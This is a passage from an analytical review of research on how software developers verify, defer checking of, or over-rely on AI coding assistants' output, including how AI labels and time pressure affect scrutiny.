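The rule also leaves out the option of writing the code by hand. In the interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior developers chose between AI and manual work largely according to whether they could check the result. They were more cautious than the researchers had expected from earlier studies, which tend to treat beginners as likely to accept wrong answers. The paper attributes this caution to mistakes having more serious consequences for newcomers. If so, they check more because *L* is higher for them, although the evidence is the developers' own accounts of what they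 do.

### Accepting first and checking later

Developers can also accept code immediately and defer checking it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers using the version of Copilot available in August 2022. Each spent up to about 20 minutes on a task such as cleaning data or writing tests. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched their recordings and labelled what they were doing at each point as one of 12 activities. They spent more time verifying suggestions than on any other activity, an average of 22.4% of the session.

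Participants accepted 34% of the suggestions overall. They accepted only 12% of those that appeared while they were thinking about new code to write, but 98% of those for which they chose the label "deferring thought".

The acceptance rate was bound to be close to 100%, because the label was for accepting a suggestion without completely verifying it while planning to verify it later. The 98% is therefore not evidence of blind acceptance. Programmers also had good reasons to wait. Copilot showed its suggestions in plain grey, and accepting one turned on the colours that make code easier to read. It sometimes offered code one line at a time, and a line could refer to a function that it hadn't suggested yet. Waiting for the rest made the check easier and more likely to find a fault.

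Participants verified 53.2% of deferred suggestions immediately after accepting them. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many of the rest participants checked later in the session. Participants edited 53% of deferred suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting. There were only 61 deferrals, so the percentages are rough. Including the checking done after acceptance raised the average time spent verifying a deferred suggestion from about 3 seconds to 15, so a researcher who stopped timing at acceptance would have missed most of it.

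Putting off the check on one line does little harm, because the developer still remembers what the line is for. With an agent's change to 14 files, the developer may have forgotten the details by the next day, and other code may already depend on the change. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) found that some students committed code that appeared to work and discovered the errors only when the program ran. The paper concludes that finding a fault at that point takes substantially more effort than checking at the start would have. This conclusion rests on the students' descriptions rather than measured hours. Some students also lacked the knowledge to recognise an error in complex code, so an earlier check might have found nothing.

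### When finding a fault makes more work

A developer who finds a fault has to fix it or explain it to someone, which gives them a reason not to look very hard. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors in some. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. About half, chosen at random, also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

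People who had to enter the right value missed more of the errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared when the researchers took age, attitudes and other factors into account. The extra work seems to have discouraged mistaken objections as well as justified ones. The same effect could do more harm in programming, where a needless objection may waste a few minutes but a missed fault may waste hours. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct them, so that nobody makes work for themselves by finding an error.

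The experiment also shows how much *d* depends on the type of fault. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. They spent about as long on correct figures as on incorrect ones (55 and 54 seconds), so they don't seem to have sensed which figures were worth checking for longer.

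Unlike in the maze study, a bonus made no consistent difference here, but the two payments were very different. The larger maze bonus was 50 cents for every right answer. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, an expected gain of about 7.5 pence for an average participant over the whole task. They also point out that people may already have been doing their best. More money would not help someone who didn't understand the reporting rules.

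Both experiments used online workers who would not have to live with the consequences of a mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters a great deal. Five of the studies it covers found automation bias among online workers with no stake in the task. Seven others gave experts a task that matched their real work, and found much weaker evidence of it or none. This roughly fits the cost-benefit account, since the experts had more reason to care about being right. But they also knew more, which makes checking easier and more effective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of incentives. It is still a reason to expect less over-reliance among professional developers than in experiments with online workers.

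### Weighing the costs badly

Developers may consider whether a check is worthwhile and still decide wrongly. For instance, they may overestimate what it would find or give too little weight to problems that come later.

There is some evidence that people judge their own checks poorly. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 527 researchers who program each described a task they had done with an AI tool and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. More than half (52.8%) mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. This preference for the easiest check fits the view that developers check only as much as seems worthwhile, and the engineers in the Cline study behaved similarly. But the researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described, and was more closely related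 to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Someone who feels sure after a quick run may therefore see no point in a better check, even if the run could not have exposed the fault.

Knowing about the risks does not necessarily make developers more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew about agents' security or privacy problems approved agents' actions without close review more often than other developers did. If awareness raised their estimate of *L*, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, in which case awareness may have had no effect.

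The tendency to give too little weight to problems that come later is familiar in psychology. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven students and seven professional developers who each worked on their own projects for an hour while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model, and labelled each action with any cognitive biases they thought it showed. They found at least one bias in 56.4% of the actions that involved a model, and their totals imply about 44% for the rest.

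Instant gratification was the most common bias in the actions involving a model. Zhou and colleagues define it as preferring a quick reward even when it will introduce errors in the long run. They saw it in 156 of the 808 actions and in 13 of the 14 participants. One participant pasted styling code from ChatGPT without being sure it would work. The code overwrote his existing styles and broke the page, and he had to go back to ChatGPT to restore it.

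This bias would shrink *L* in the rule. Checking takes time now and fixing a fault takes time later, so a developer may count five future hours as only two and a half. The ten-minute check on the routine change then seems worth only nine minutes, and the developer skips it. Someone who expects a colleague to do the repair may skip the check even without this bias, because the colleague would be the one spending the five hours.

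However, participants later reversed actions labelled as instant gratification no more often than actions involving a model overall (29.5% for both). They reversed 43.4% of the actions labelled as fixation, which means sticking to an initial assumption despite evidence against it. These rates count somewhat against the idea that the quick choices were bad, but an hour is too short to settle it because the harm from instant gratification is supposed to come later. Zhou and colleagues also treat reversals as a lower bound on the damage.

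It is also hard to tell a bias from a sensible shortcut by watching a programmer. Another participant wanted a dashboard but did not want to deal with HTML. He pasted in ChatGPT's code without reading it, and when that failed he did the same with a second assistant. After seven minutes he had a version that ran without errors. Zhou and colleagues put this down to a group of biases that includes automation bias. The shortcut was sensible if he only needed the dashboard for a week, but he may regret not having read the code if he has to maintain it for years. Labelling his choice as biased means assuming that reading the code would have been worth the effort, which nobody measured.

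Zhou and colleagues also noticed more biased interactions among participants with the heaviest development work, and they suggest that cognitive load and time pressure probably reduce scrutiny. They call this observation preliminary. That group had only two participants, and the researchers did not measure their cognitive load or set them a deadline.

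## The view that demanding work gets more scrutiny

Developers may also become more careful when a task is hard. Suppose someone is adding refunds to an online shop. They let an assistant write the refund form, which resembles every other form on the site, and glance at the result. The refund calculation is harder because it has to handle discounts and partial returns, so they either read the assistant's code line by line or write the calculation by hand. If most developers work like this, over-reliance should be worst on routine work.

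It is reasonable to expect developers to check demanding work more closely, because many know that language models make more mistakes on complicated problems. Developers also tend to like hard problems and want to do them themselves. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, cite earlier research in which developers rated writing tests and documentation as their least enjoyable work and were most likely to hand it to AI. They most enjoyed building new features and were least likely to hand that over.

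But tests check code, so a developer who leaves them to the assistant because they are boring also leaves it some of the checking. The test that came with `merge_bookings` missed the fault in it.

The refund developer's two options also need different evidence, because only reading the assistant's calculation closely counts as scrutiny. A developer who writes the calculation by hand avoids over-reliance by not relying on the assistant at all, and we learn little from that about how well the same person would check generated code.

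### Two modes of using Copilot

In *Grounded Copilot*, an early study of the tool, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) found something close to this pattern. They watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, use Copilot for 20–40 minutes each, and concluded that programmers switched between two modes.

| | Acceleration | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmer knows | What to write next | Not sure how to proceed |
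| Usual way of prompting Copilot | Typing code as normal | Writing a comment that describes what they want |
| Usual way of checking | A glance for the expected function names and structure | Close reading, often with the documentation |
| Total time, all participants | 104.7 minutes | 248.6 minutes |

Participants explored more when the task involved unfamiliar libraries, and they spent longer checking in a task that required unfamiliar networking code. Running the code took up a larger share of checking time in acceleration mode than in exploration. Barke and colleagues explain that code written during exploration was often too incomplete to run, and that close reading took so much time that it left a smaller share for everything else.

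The quick checks in acceleration mode aren't necessarily careless, because a programmer who already has a line in mind only needs to see whether Copilot's line matches it. One participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. But a programmer checking this way would probably miss the fault in `merge_bookings`.

Participants checked more when they were exploring, but they also relied on Copilot more. The participants most excited about Copilot were the most inclined to explore with it, and one who made little progress admitted to having been "a little too reliant". Checking was also harder for people who didn't know the material. One participant had never used a particular library but felt "pretty confident" in a suggestion because Copilot kept offering the same method. Repetition is weak evidence, since all the suggestions came from one model and could share a mistake. Another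 participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. Although the fault was visible, the participant spent a long time on an unrelated fix and never finished the task.

Unfamiliar work may therefore get more scrutiny and still end in more over-reliance, if the developer can't tell what is wrong.

### Human code with an AI label

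In a more controlled experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested whether developers read code differently when they believe that AI wrote it (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026). The 32 participants were practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file.

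People wrote all of the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predated ChatGPT and Copilot. The researchers added faults such as a wrong variable. In two of the four files, a header attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, an invented tool. The researchers rotated these labels, so some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one. Differences in the code therefore can't explain the results.

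An eye tracker provided two measures:

- **Fixation duration.** A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds. The total for a passage indicates how long the reviewer spent taking it in.
- **Saccade length.** A saccade is the quick jump from one fixation to the next. Short jumps usually mean close reading and long ones mean skimming, so the researchers used the length of the jumps as a proxy for thoroughness.

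Participants looked longer at code with the label. For six lines of nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds (33%) to an average of 15. For a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds (60%). It made almost no difference for very short passages. The jumps were about as long with the label as without it, mostly between 85 and 110 pixels.

This view would predict the larger effect on complex code, and one participant, a game developer, gave a reason for it. The developer said that a person who writes something strangely complex probably has a reason, but the same complexity in AI-written code just looks strange, which makes the reader suspicious.

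The 60% is a rough figure because participants read at very different speeds and the experiment had only seven passages. The researchers also varied each passage's label but not its difficulty, so the 25 lines may differ from the others in more than complexity.

Besides attributing the code to AI, the label also highlighted the passage in the editor and included a header with the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used this prompt in their reviews, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to check whether they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore come from comparing the code with a description, which could help with human-written code too. Showing the prompt and the highlighting in both versions would have separated this effect from distrust of AI.

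### Why looking time and jump length can differ

Suppose a reviewer reads `merge_bookings` twice in the same way, a word or so at a time. The second reading doubles their total fixation time, and stopping at the faulty line for ten seconds to think would also increase it. Either habit could reveal the fault, but neither would change the average length of their saccades (the jumps between fixations).

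Khojah and colleagues seem to go a little too far in concluding that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. Reviewers did not skim less, but they may have reread the code or paused to think, which would also make a review more thorough. The paper cites earlier research in which longer fixation on faulty code was associated with finding more of the faults, which is some reason to think the extra seconds were useful.

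But people also look longer at code when they are confused, which makes such times hard to interpret. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, a five-day field study (2026), developers spent an average of 101 seconds interpreting chat answers they had asked for, but only 45 seconds when the assistant had started the chat. The paper treats the shorter time as a sign that those suggestions were easier to understand, but it could also mean that developers checked them less.

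Khojah and colleagues chose not to count how many of the added faults each participant found, although the counts would have helped to settle the matter. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

A label may also change where reviewers look. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers who thought a machine had written a change shifted their gaze from the code to its tests. The Chalmers participants had no tests to look at. With `merge_bookings`, a reviewer who shifted attention in this way would have looked at the test that passes.

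### What developers keep for themselves

Some developers avoid using AI on hard tasks. *How customization supports developer engagement* (Fraser, Deng and Thai, 2025), a summary published by Google's DORA research programme, describes an eye-tracking study by a student research team at the University of California, Berkeley. Student developers with one to five years of Python experience completed two short tasks, one involving an unfamiliar library and the other requiring them to work out what a cryptic function did. The summary reports that participants gave the AI chat less than 1% of their visual attention when interpreting code, compared with nearly 19% during mechanical work such as installing packages and writing standard code. Participants often worked by hand to keep control and understand the code, and ignored even accurate suggestions that would have saved time.

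The gap is large, but neither this summary nor a second account in Harlan and Fadden's *The new AI literacy* (2026) gives the number of participants. If there were only a handful, one or two people's habits could explain much of the gap. The figures also cover only the chat, so participants may have paid more attention to suggestions in the editor.

Harlan and Fadden take the result as a sign that experienced developers know when to turn AI off. But someone who never looks at the chat has not checked whether its answer is right, and ignoring an accurate suggestion is usually classified as under-reliance. Neither account reports whether the participants understood the function better because they worked alone.

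Developers also can't work alone on a task they don't know how to do. Harlan and Fadden describe a mechanical engineering student, interviewed for a separate Berkeley study, who writes the code for basic sensors herself but uses AI for complex sensors whose functions she doesn't know, then adjusts the result by hand. Participants in Barke and colleagues' study also turned to Copilot when they did not know how to proceed. Developers may do a task themselves when it requires them to understand code, but give it to AI when it requires knowledge they lack.

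Coding agents make it harder for developers to keep the difficult part of a task for themselves. When a developer opens a finished change to 14 files, the agent has already written the refund calculation as well as the form. The developer can still write the calculation by hand, but that means discarding code that seems to work.

### Fewer and longer checks

Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, had 20 students each complete four programming tasks, two with Copilot's chat and two without outside help. Students working alone checked their code often and briefly, and some tested each small piece before moving on. With Copilot they checked less often but for longer at a time, although the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 16 students who had Copilot write most of the code, 11 read through it to judge its quality and see whether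 it followed the approach they had in mind. Those who said they were sceptical of generated code described checking it especially deliberately.

It is hard to say whether one long check is better than several short ones. Testing the joining step of `merge_bookings` right after writing it lets a programmer focus on that step alone, while reading the finished function lets them see how the parts fit together. Raters judged 32 of the 40 solutions written with Copilot correct, compared with 18 of the 40 written without it. Seven of the Copilot solutions had a flawed or missing basic approach, even though the students had no time limit.

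The students did not generally keep the hardest part for themselves. They spent significantly less time coming up with ideas when they had Copilot, and no other stage of the work differed significantly. Four students gave Copilot the whole problem statement. Saghi and colleagues report that even students who felt able to develop their own ideas relied on it heavily, and one described a constant temptation to stop thinking. The refund developer does nearly the opposite, delegating the form and keeping the calculation.

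One of the four who handed over the whole problem also said he never trusted the model and that he tested its output on different examples. People can evidently rely heavily on a model and still check its output closely, so in a study that measures only how much people delegate, the results may be misleading about how carefully they work.

In October 2024 and again in April 2025, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI coding assistants, and 95 people answered both times. In the study, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and the balance of work shifted modestly towards verification.

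This need not mean they checked more, because respondents reported spending less time on most development tasks. If an engineer used to write code for 20 hours a week and check it for 10, and now spends 8 hours on each, checking has risen from a third of the total to half but fallen by two hours. The questionnaire may also have missed some scrutiny, because directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it do not fit neatly into the six tasks it covered. Vella and Blincoe propose a separate category for this, supervisory engineering work.

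### What developers say and what they do

In a 2025 survey by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, cited by Vella and Blincoe, more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output than trusted it. However, this distrust may not reliably lead to better checking.

Participants' accounts in the Chalmers experiment were a poor guide to their behaviour. Many said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length as on unlabelled code. Twenty of the 32 said they had treated all the code alike, but they still tended to give the labelled passages or the prompt some extra attention. One test manager, who trusted AI code more than human code and claimed to give it little attention unless there was time to spare, also spent longer on the labelled passages.

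Attitudes seem to have had more influence on what reviewers looked for. Twelve participants said they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those with more trust in AI expected sound logic and looked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those with less trust concentrated on the logic. If two such reviewers each spent 40 seconds on `merge_bookings`, the more trusting one would find a neat function with sensible names and probably approve it, while the less trusting one would be more likely to notice what happens to the afternoon booking.

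People can also misjudge how long their work takes. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. An engineer who reports spending more time on verification could be wrong by a similar margin.

### Time to be careful

Most of these studies gave participants ample opportunity to be careful. The Chalmers reviewers had nearly eight seconds per line, in a quiet room, with no other files to keep in mind. Saghi and colleagues let students go past the suggested 15 minutes, and participants in Barke and colleagues' study would not have to maintain the code they accepted.

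The other two views lead to much the same prediction here. In the flight simulator, people whose only task was to monitor the system caught its failures very well. On the cost-benefit account, more checks are worth doing because suspicion makes a fault seem more likely and spare time makes checking less of a burden. These studies therefore give some support to the idea that difficulty can make developers more careful, but they can't show that it still does when attention or time is short.

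The views differ more clearly when a developer has a hard change to review and an hour left before a release. If difficulty reliably makes developers careful, the developer should read the change closely and release it late if necessary. If attention runs out or checking comes to seem like too much effort, the change is more likely to go out on time with some of its code unread.

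## Does time pressure increase reliance?

Few researchers have set programmers a time limit and measured how it changes their use of AI. The most direct test is the user study in which Padmakumar and colleagues tried out their offloading score. Developers with one hour to finish a task handed over a larger share of it to the AI than developers with four hours. However, the researchers assumed that time pressure raises reliance and used this difference to show that their score worked, which weakens it as evidence. Experiments on other kinds of AI advice and older research on software teams in a hurry provide indirect evidence.

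### One hour or four

Padmakumar and colleagues recruited their 40 US-based freelancers through the website Upwork. Each built one of four small applications: a work timer that suggests breaks, a recipe finder, a board for arranging pictures, or a project planner. The researchers randomly assigned half the developers a one-hour limit and the other half a four-hour limit. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, and most relied mainly on Claude or ChatGPT.

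A program recorded their keystrokes, clicks and screens as they worked. A language model turned each recording into a list of steps, such as editing a stylesheet or trying out the timer. A second model picked out the steps that involved AI and, for each one, listed the steps an average person would have needed to get the same result by hand.

Suppose a session has ten steps, two of which involve AI, and the model replaces each of those two with four steps done by hand. Without AI, the session would have taken 8 + 2 × 4 = 16 steps. With *m* = 16 and *n* = 10, the offloading score is (16 − 10)/16 = 0.375, so the tool saved an estimated three-eighths of the work.

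| Average per developer | One hour | Four hours | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of the final code traced to AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX question, 7-point scale) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the time limit had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, so only the first two differences count as significant. The average offloading score was higher under the one-hour limit in all four tasks.

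Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly more often, in 25.6% of the interactions that the researchers labelled, compared with 11.9% for developers with four hours. They rejected it less often, in 15.6% of interactions compared with 22.8%. They asked the AI to carry out a piece of work more often and to help with planning less often. One developer with four hours read through the assistant's proposed redesign of the break timer, did not apply it, and went on testing and editing by hand.

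These labels describe what happened to the output rather than how carefully anyone checked it. "Reuse" includes code that a developer pasted in and then tested thoroughly. "Reject" means only that the later steps show no visible trace of the output, so it includes suggestions the developer forgot about.

Developers in both groups used AI about equally often, in an average of 17 steps with one hour and 18 with four. The difference in manual steps was larger, with 132 in the one-hour group and 157 in the four-hour group, but the difference in total steps was not significant.

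A developer can therefore get a higher score without having the AI do any more work. If the developer in the ten-step example skips two tests they would have run by hand, eight steps remain out of an estimated 14, and the score rises from 0.375 to 0.43. In that case, the developer would be checking the code less. But the score would rise by the same amount if they skipped two rounds of adjusting the colours, which would do no harm, and the averages don't distinguish between these cases.

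### Why the test is partly circular

Padmakumar and colleagues used time pressure to test their measure of reliance because earlier experiments had linked it to greater reliance. They reasoned that a valid measure should give higher scores to people with less time, and when it did, they took this as evidence that the measure was valid. Citing the same result as proof that time pressure raises reliance is therefore partly circular. If the two groups had scored the same, the researchers would have had as much reason to doubt the measure as the effect.

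The argument is not fully circular, because the formula does not include the time limit and the groups could have scored the same. The researchers also tested the score by asking 20 of the developers to judge the model's replacements for five of their own steps. The developers agreed that over 60% were reasonable and disagreed about 15%. The scores hardly changed when the researchers used a different model or reworded some of the steps. If these grounds are enough to trust the score, the difference between the groups is evidence about time pressure.

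Several other measures showed no significant difference, including the number of interactions with AI and the share of time spent using it. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than these measures, but the effect could also be modest or limited to certain ways of measuring it.

The replacement steps are another weakness of the score. In one example, a developer accepted an assistant's changes to make a page work on phones. The model replaced this step with nine, which included trying the page at several screen widths, running the tests and saving the change with a clear description. A freelancer with an hour for the whole job might have skipped some of these even without AI. If so, the score counts work that nobody would have done as work saved by the tool, and this probably happens more often in the hurried group.

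It is also unclear how hurried that group felt, because the researchers used only the NASA-TLX question about mental demand, not the one about time demand. An hour may be plenty of time to build a break timer if an agent writes the code.

The study's most important limitation here is that the researchers did not count the faults developers missed. They tested how well developers knew their own programs, but someone can know a program well and still ship a faulty function like `merge_bookings`. The direct evidence of skipped checking comes from two heavy users. When interviewed about features they had misremembered, they said they had asked for a "typical" version and never verified what they got.

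The study is therefore reasonable evidence that developers with less time do less of the work themselves. It does not show whether they also leave more faults in the code.

### Following wrong advice against the clock

Missed mistakes are easier to count outside programming, because the experimenter can use questions with known answers and decide when the AI will be wrong. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Everything needed to check the AI's advice was on the screen, as it often is with code, but checking it took some effort.

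The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a medicine that worked but was second best 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed. To create time pressure, they showed two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. When the second timer ran out, it turned red and counted into negative numbers, but people didn't have to stop.

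In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers throughout or without them. Some saw the AI's advice before they answered. Others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice, and a third group got a random mix that included some puzzles with no advice.

| When advice appeared | Bad advice followed, without → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score (0 to 1) |
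|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| After the person answered | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| Random mixture | 50% → 44% | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Never | n/a | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 |

The increase from 41% to 59% was significant (*p* = 0.008) and is the clearest evidence here that time pressure can increase over-reliance. But the same people's accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, and at 41 seconds a puzzle they could get through about 29 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 16. People without any advice also sped up, and their score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Relying on the AI was a fairly good strategy for someone in a hurry, even though people followed more bad advice. It would be a worse strategy in programming if the occasional wrong answer took hours to repair.

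An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues found no significant effect. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with timers and blocks without them. When advice came first, they followed 56% of the bad advice with timers and 51% without (*p* = 0.13). The researchers noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept up the pace after it was removed, which would have made the timed and untimed blocks more alike. They thought of this explanation after seeing the data, but they then designed the larger experiment to avoid the problem and found the effect.

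If developers carry over their habits in the same way, a rushed week before a release could affect how they review code in the quiet week that follows. Researchers who compared the two weeks would then find little difference and might wrongly conclude that deadlines don't matter.

The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on whether people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the recommendation. Giving them less time for the final decision usually reduced their reliance on the AI. The two findings are consistent if people in a hurry choose whichever answer takes the least further work. They can save time by keeping an answer they have already given or, if they see the advice first, by accepting it.

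Programming assistants nearly always offer code before the developer has worked out their own answer. When a developer first looks at `merge_bookings`, the code is already in the editor, and writing another version to compare with it would take longer than accepting it. A developer reviewing an agent's finished change is even further from having their own answer. The experiments in which advice came first are therefore probably the better guide to programming.

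Having to answer before seeing the AI's advice may help the people who rely on AI most. Among participants under time pressure, those who tended to follow bad advice scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. This result is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

### When people answer first

Two other experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and their results are less tidy. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone get about 55% of these right, which is barely better than tossing a coin, and the AI's advice was right for exactly half of the reviews. Everyone worked under three kinds of payment, in random order:

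- a bonus of 50 cents for each right answer
- the same bonus, with a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer
- the same bonus, but only for right answers given within 30 seconds.

A third of the participants saw only the advice, a third saw it with the supposedly telling words highlighted, and a third saw it with an explanation ChatGPT wrote.

Under the time limit, participants who saw written explanations corrected their own mistakes less often when the AI was right and kept their own right answers less often when it was wrong. Both changes were significant. The other two groups showed no significant change. When Haduong and Smith analysed all the groups together in a statistical model, time pressure was associated with less resistance to wrong advice but had no clear effect on how often participants took good advice.

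Hurried people seem to have become worse at deciding when to follow the AI, rather than simply more reliant on it. If they had just followed it more, they would have taken more of its good advice too. However, one participant did describe simple reliance: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

The participants also rushed more than they needed to. They took about 30 seconds per review when there was no limit, but only 20 on average when they had a 30-second timer. A visible deadline may therefore lead people to spend less time checking than the deadline allows. Even if a developer with an hour before a release feels that there is no time to test anything, ten minutes might be enough to run the most important test.

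The threat of losing money, by contrast, led people to spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, as the cost-benefit account would predict when mistakes cost more. Their accuracy hardly changed, though, probably because the task was so close to guesswork that extra care could do little to help. Pressure to be right and pressure to be quick, which a release date usually combines, can evidently have opposite effects.

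In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

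The system's help improved accuracy under every time limit, and most under the tighter ones. That pattern is desirable, since people with only two seconds to look should rely more on a system that is so often right. When the system was wrong, however, its advice lowered their accuracy under all three limits. On average, people with help were also less accurate than the system alone, so they lost more by overruling good advice than they gained by correcting the system's mistakes.

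Hua and colleagues report that an earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, found the same pattern but no significant effects. They suspect that people did too well on their own to need much help. Hua's (2023) honours thesis on face recognition systems, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use*, had also found no significant effect of time pressure on overall performance, with 56 participants. The effect therefore doesn't always appear, especially when people find the task easy.

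The comparison with code is also looser here because the photographs disappeared and participants could not choose to look again. A developer with a deadline can still choose whether to recheck the code. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only two errors per person at each time limit.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people questions on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They let people consult an AI assistant and secretly controlled whether it was right. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little thought of their own. Across three experiments, the 1,372 participants chose to consult the assistant on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it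 was wrong.

According to a commentary by Shimabukuro (2026), the second experiment added time pressure with a 30-second countdown for each question. The time limit changed how well people did overall, but the pattern stayed the same. A correct assistant made up for some of the harm done by hurrying, and a faulty one still lowered accuracy. People evidently surrender with or without time pressure, and the result doesn't establish that a deadline makes them do it more.

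Together, the experiments with known answers support only the claim that people in a hurry are more likely to accept bad advice when accepting it is the quickest option and checking it would take real effort. Both conditions are common in programming. But most participants were online workers with seconds to decide, whereas a developer's deadline is usually hours or days away, which leaves some time to decide what to check.

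### Fewer faults found, but more per hour

Research on time pressure in software teams long predates AI coding assistants. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and concluded that time pressure usually makes people work faster but lowers quality. Of the papers that measured outcomes, nine supported the conclusion that quality falls. Three suggested the opposite, but the reviewers considered that evidence weak.

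The experiments on finding faults are the most relevant to checking generated code. In one, 130 students tested a program by hand. Those with a time limit found fewer faults in total but more per hour, and both differences were highly significant. In another, students reviewed the requirements for a program. Those under time pressure again found more faults per hour. They found slightly fewer in total, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.342).

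Time pressure does not always make people work faster. In an experiment on writing database queries, people under time pressure produced fewer correct queries but were no quicker. The researchers suggested that participants had no good way to speed up. Checking code may sometimes be similar, since a developer working out what `end` refers to can't do it twice as fast and can only stop earlier.

The usual pattern makes sense if people find the easy faults first. Suppose a reviewer would find six faults in an hour spent on one change, four of them in the first half-hour. Stopping after 30 minutes raises the rate from six faults an hour to eight, but leaves two more faults in the code. If a second, similar change is waiting that nobody else will read, the reviewer can find eight faults in the same hour by spending half an hour on each change. When agents produce more code than a team can read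 closely, the team may catch more faults by reviewing all of it quickly than by reviewing half of it carefully.

However, this arithmetic gives every fault equal weight. The faults that take longest to find are likely to include silent defects, because a crash or a failing test shows up early. A reviewer who stops after 30 minutes may have caught the misspelled label but missed the fault that frees the meeting room all afternoon.

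The researchers who ran the testing experiment proposed using several hurried testers instead of one with plenty of time. They calculated that such a group could find about the same number of faults with 59% less effort, or 71% more faults with the same effort. The gain depends on the testers finding different faults, so it would be smaller for a fault like the one in `merge_bookings` if every tester ran only the same supplied test.

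Hurried people may also look in the wrong place for such faults. In an eye-tracking experiment that Kuutila and colleagues describe, people choosing software to buy concentrated on broader topics when they were short of time and looked more at details when they weren't. People who were short of time but also had to justify their choice in writing searched for information best. This suggests that it could help to ask hurried code reviewers to write down why a change is correct, though choosing software to buy is a rather different task.

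In ordinary projects, people often check less under time pressure. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, making it the most common one. Testing tends to be the last stage before a release, so earlier delays reduce the time left for it. A case study at a telecoms company attributed 40% of all faults, and 70% of faults in algorithms, to time pressure. But another study found no more faults in projects with shortened schedules than in others.

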